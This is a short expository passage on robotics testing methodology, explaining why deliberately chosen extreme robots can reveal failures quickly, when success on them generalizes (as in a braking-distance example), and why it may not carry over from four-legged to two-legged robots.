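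Choosing robots deliberately is useful when the aim is to find failures. A single failure disproves the claim that a method works on every body, and testing an unusually heavy or unstable robot may reveal one sooner than testing a random sample. Success on an extreme robot can also be evidence that the method works on less extreme ones, if there is a physical reason to expect it. In Kim's braking example, a safety distance long enough for the robot with the weakest brakes is also long enough for the others at the same speed. But this reasoning doesn't apply to every difference between bodies. A method that works on a four-legged robot with twelve inputs may fail on a two-legged one with six, because the two-legged robot has to balance.
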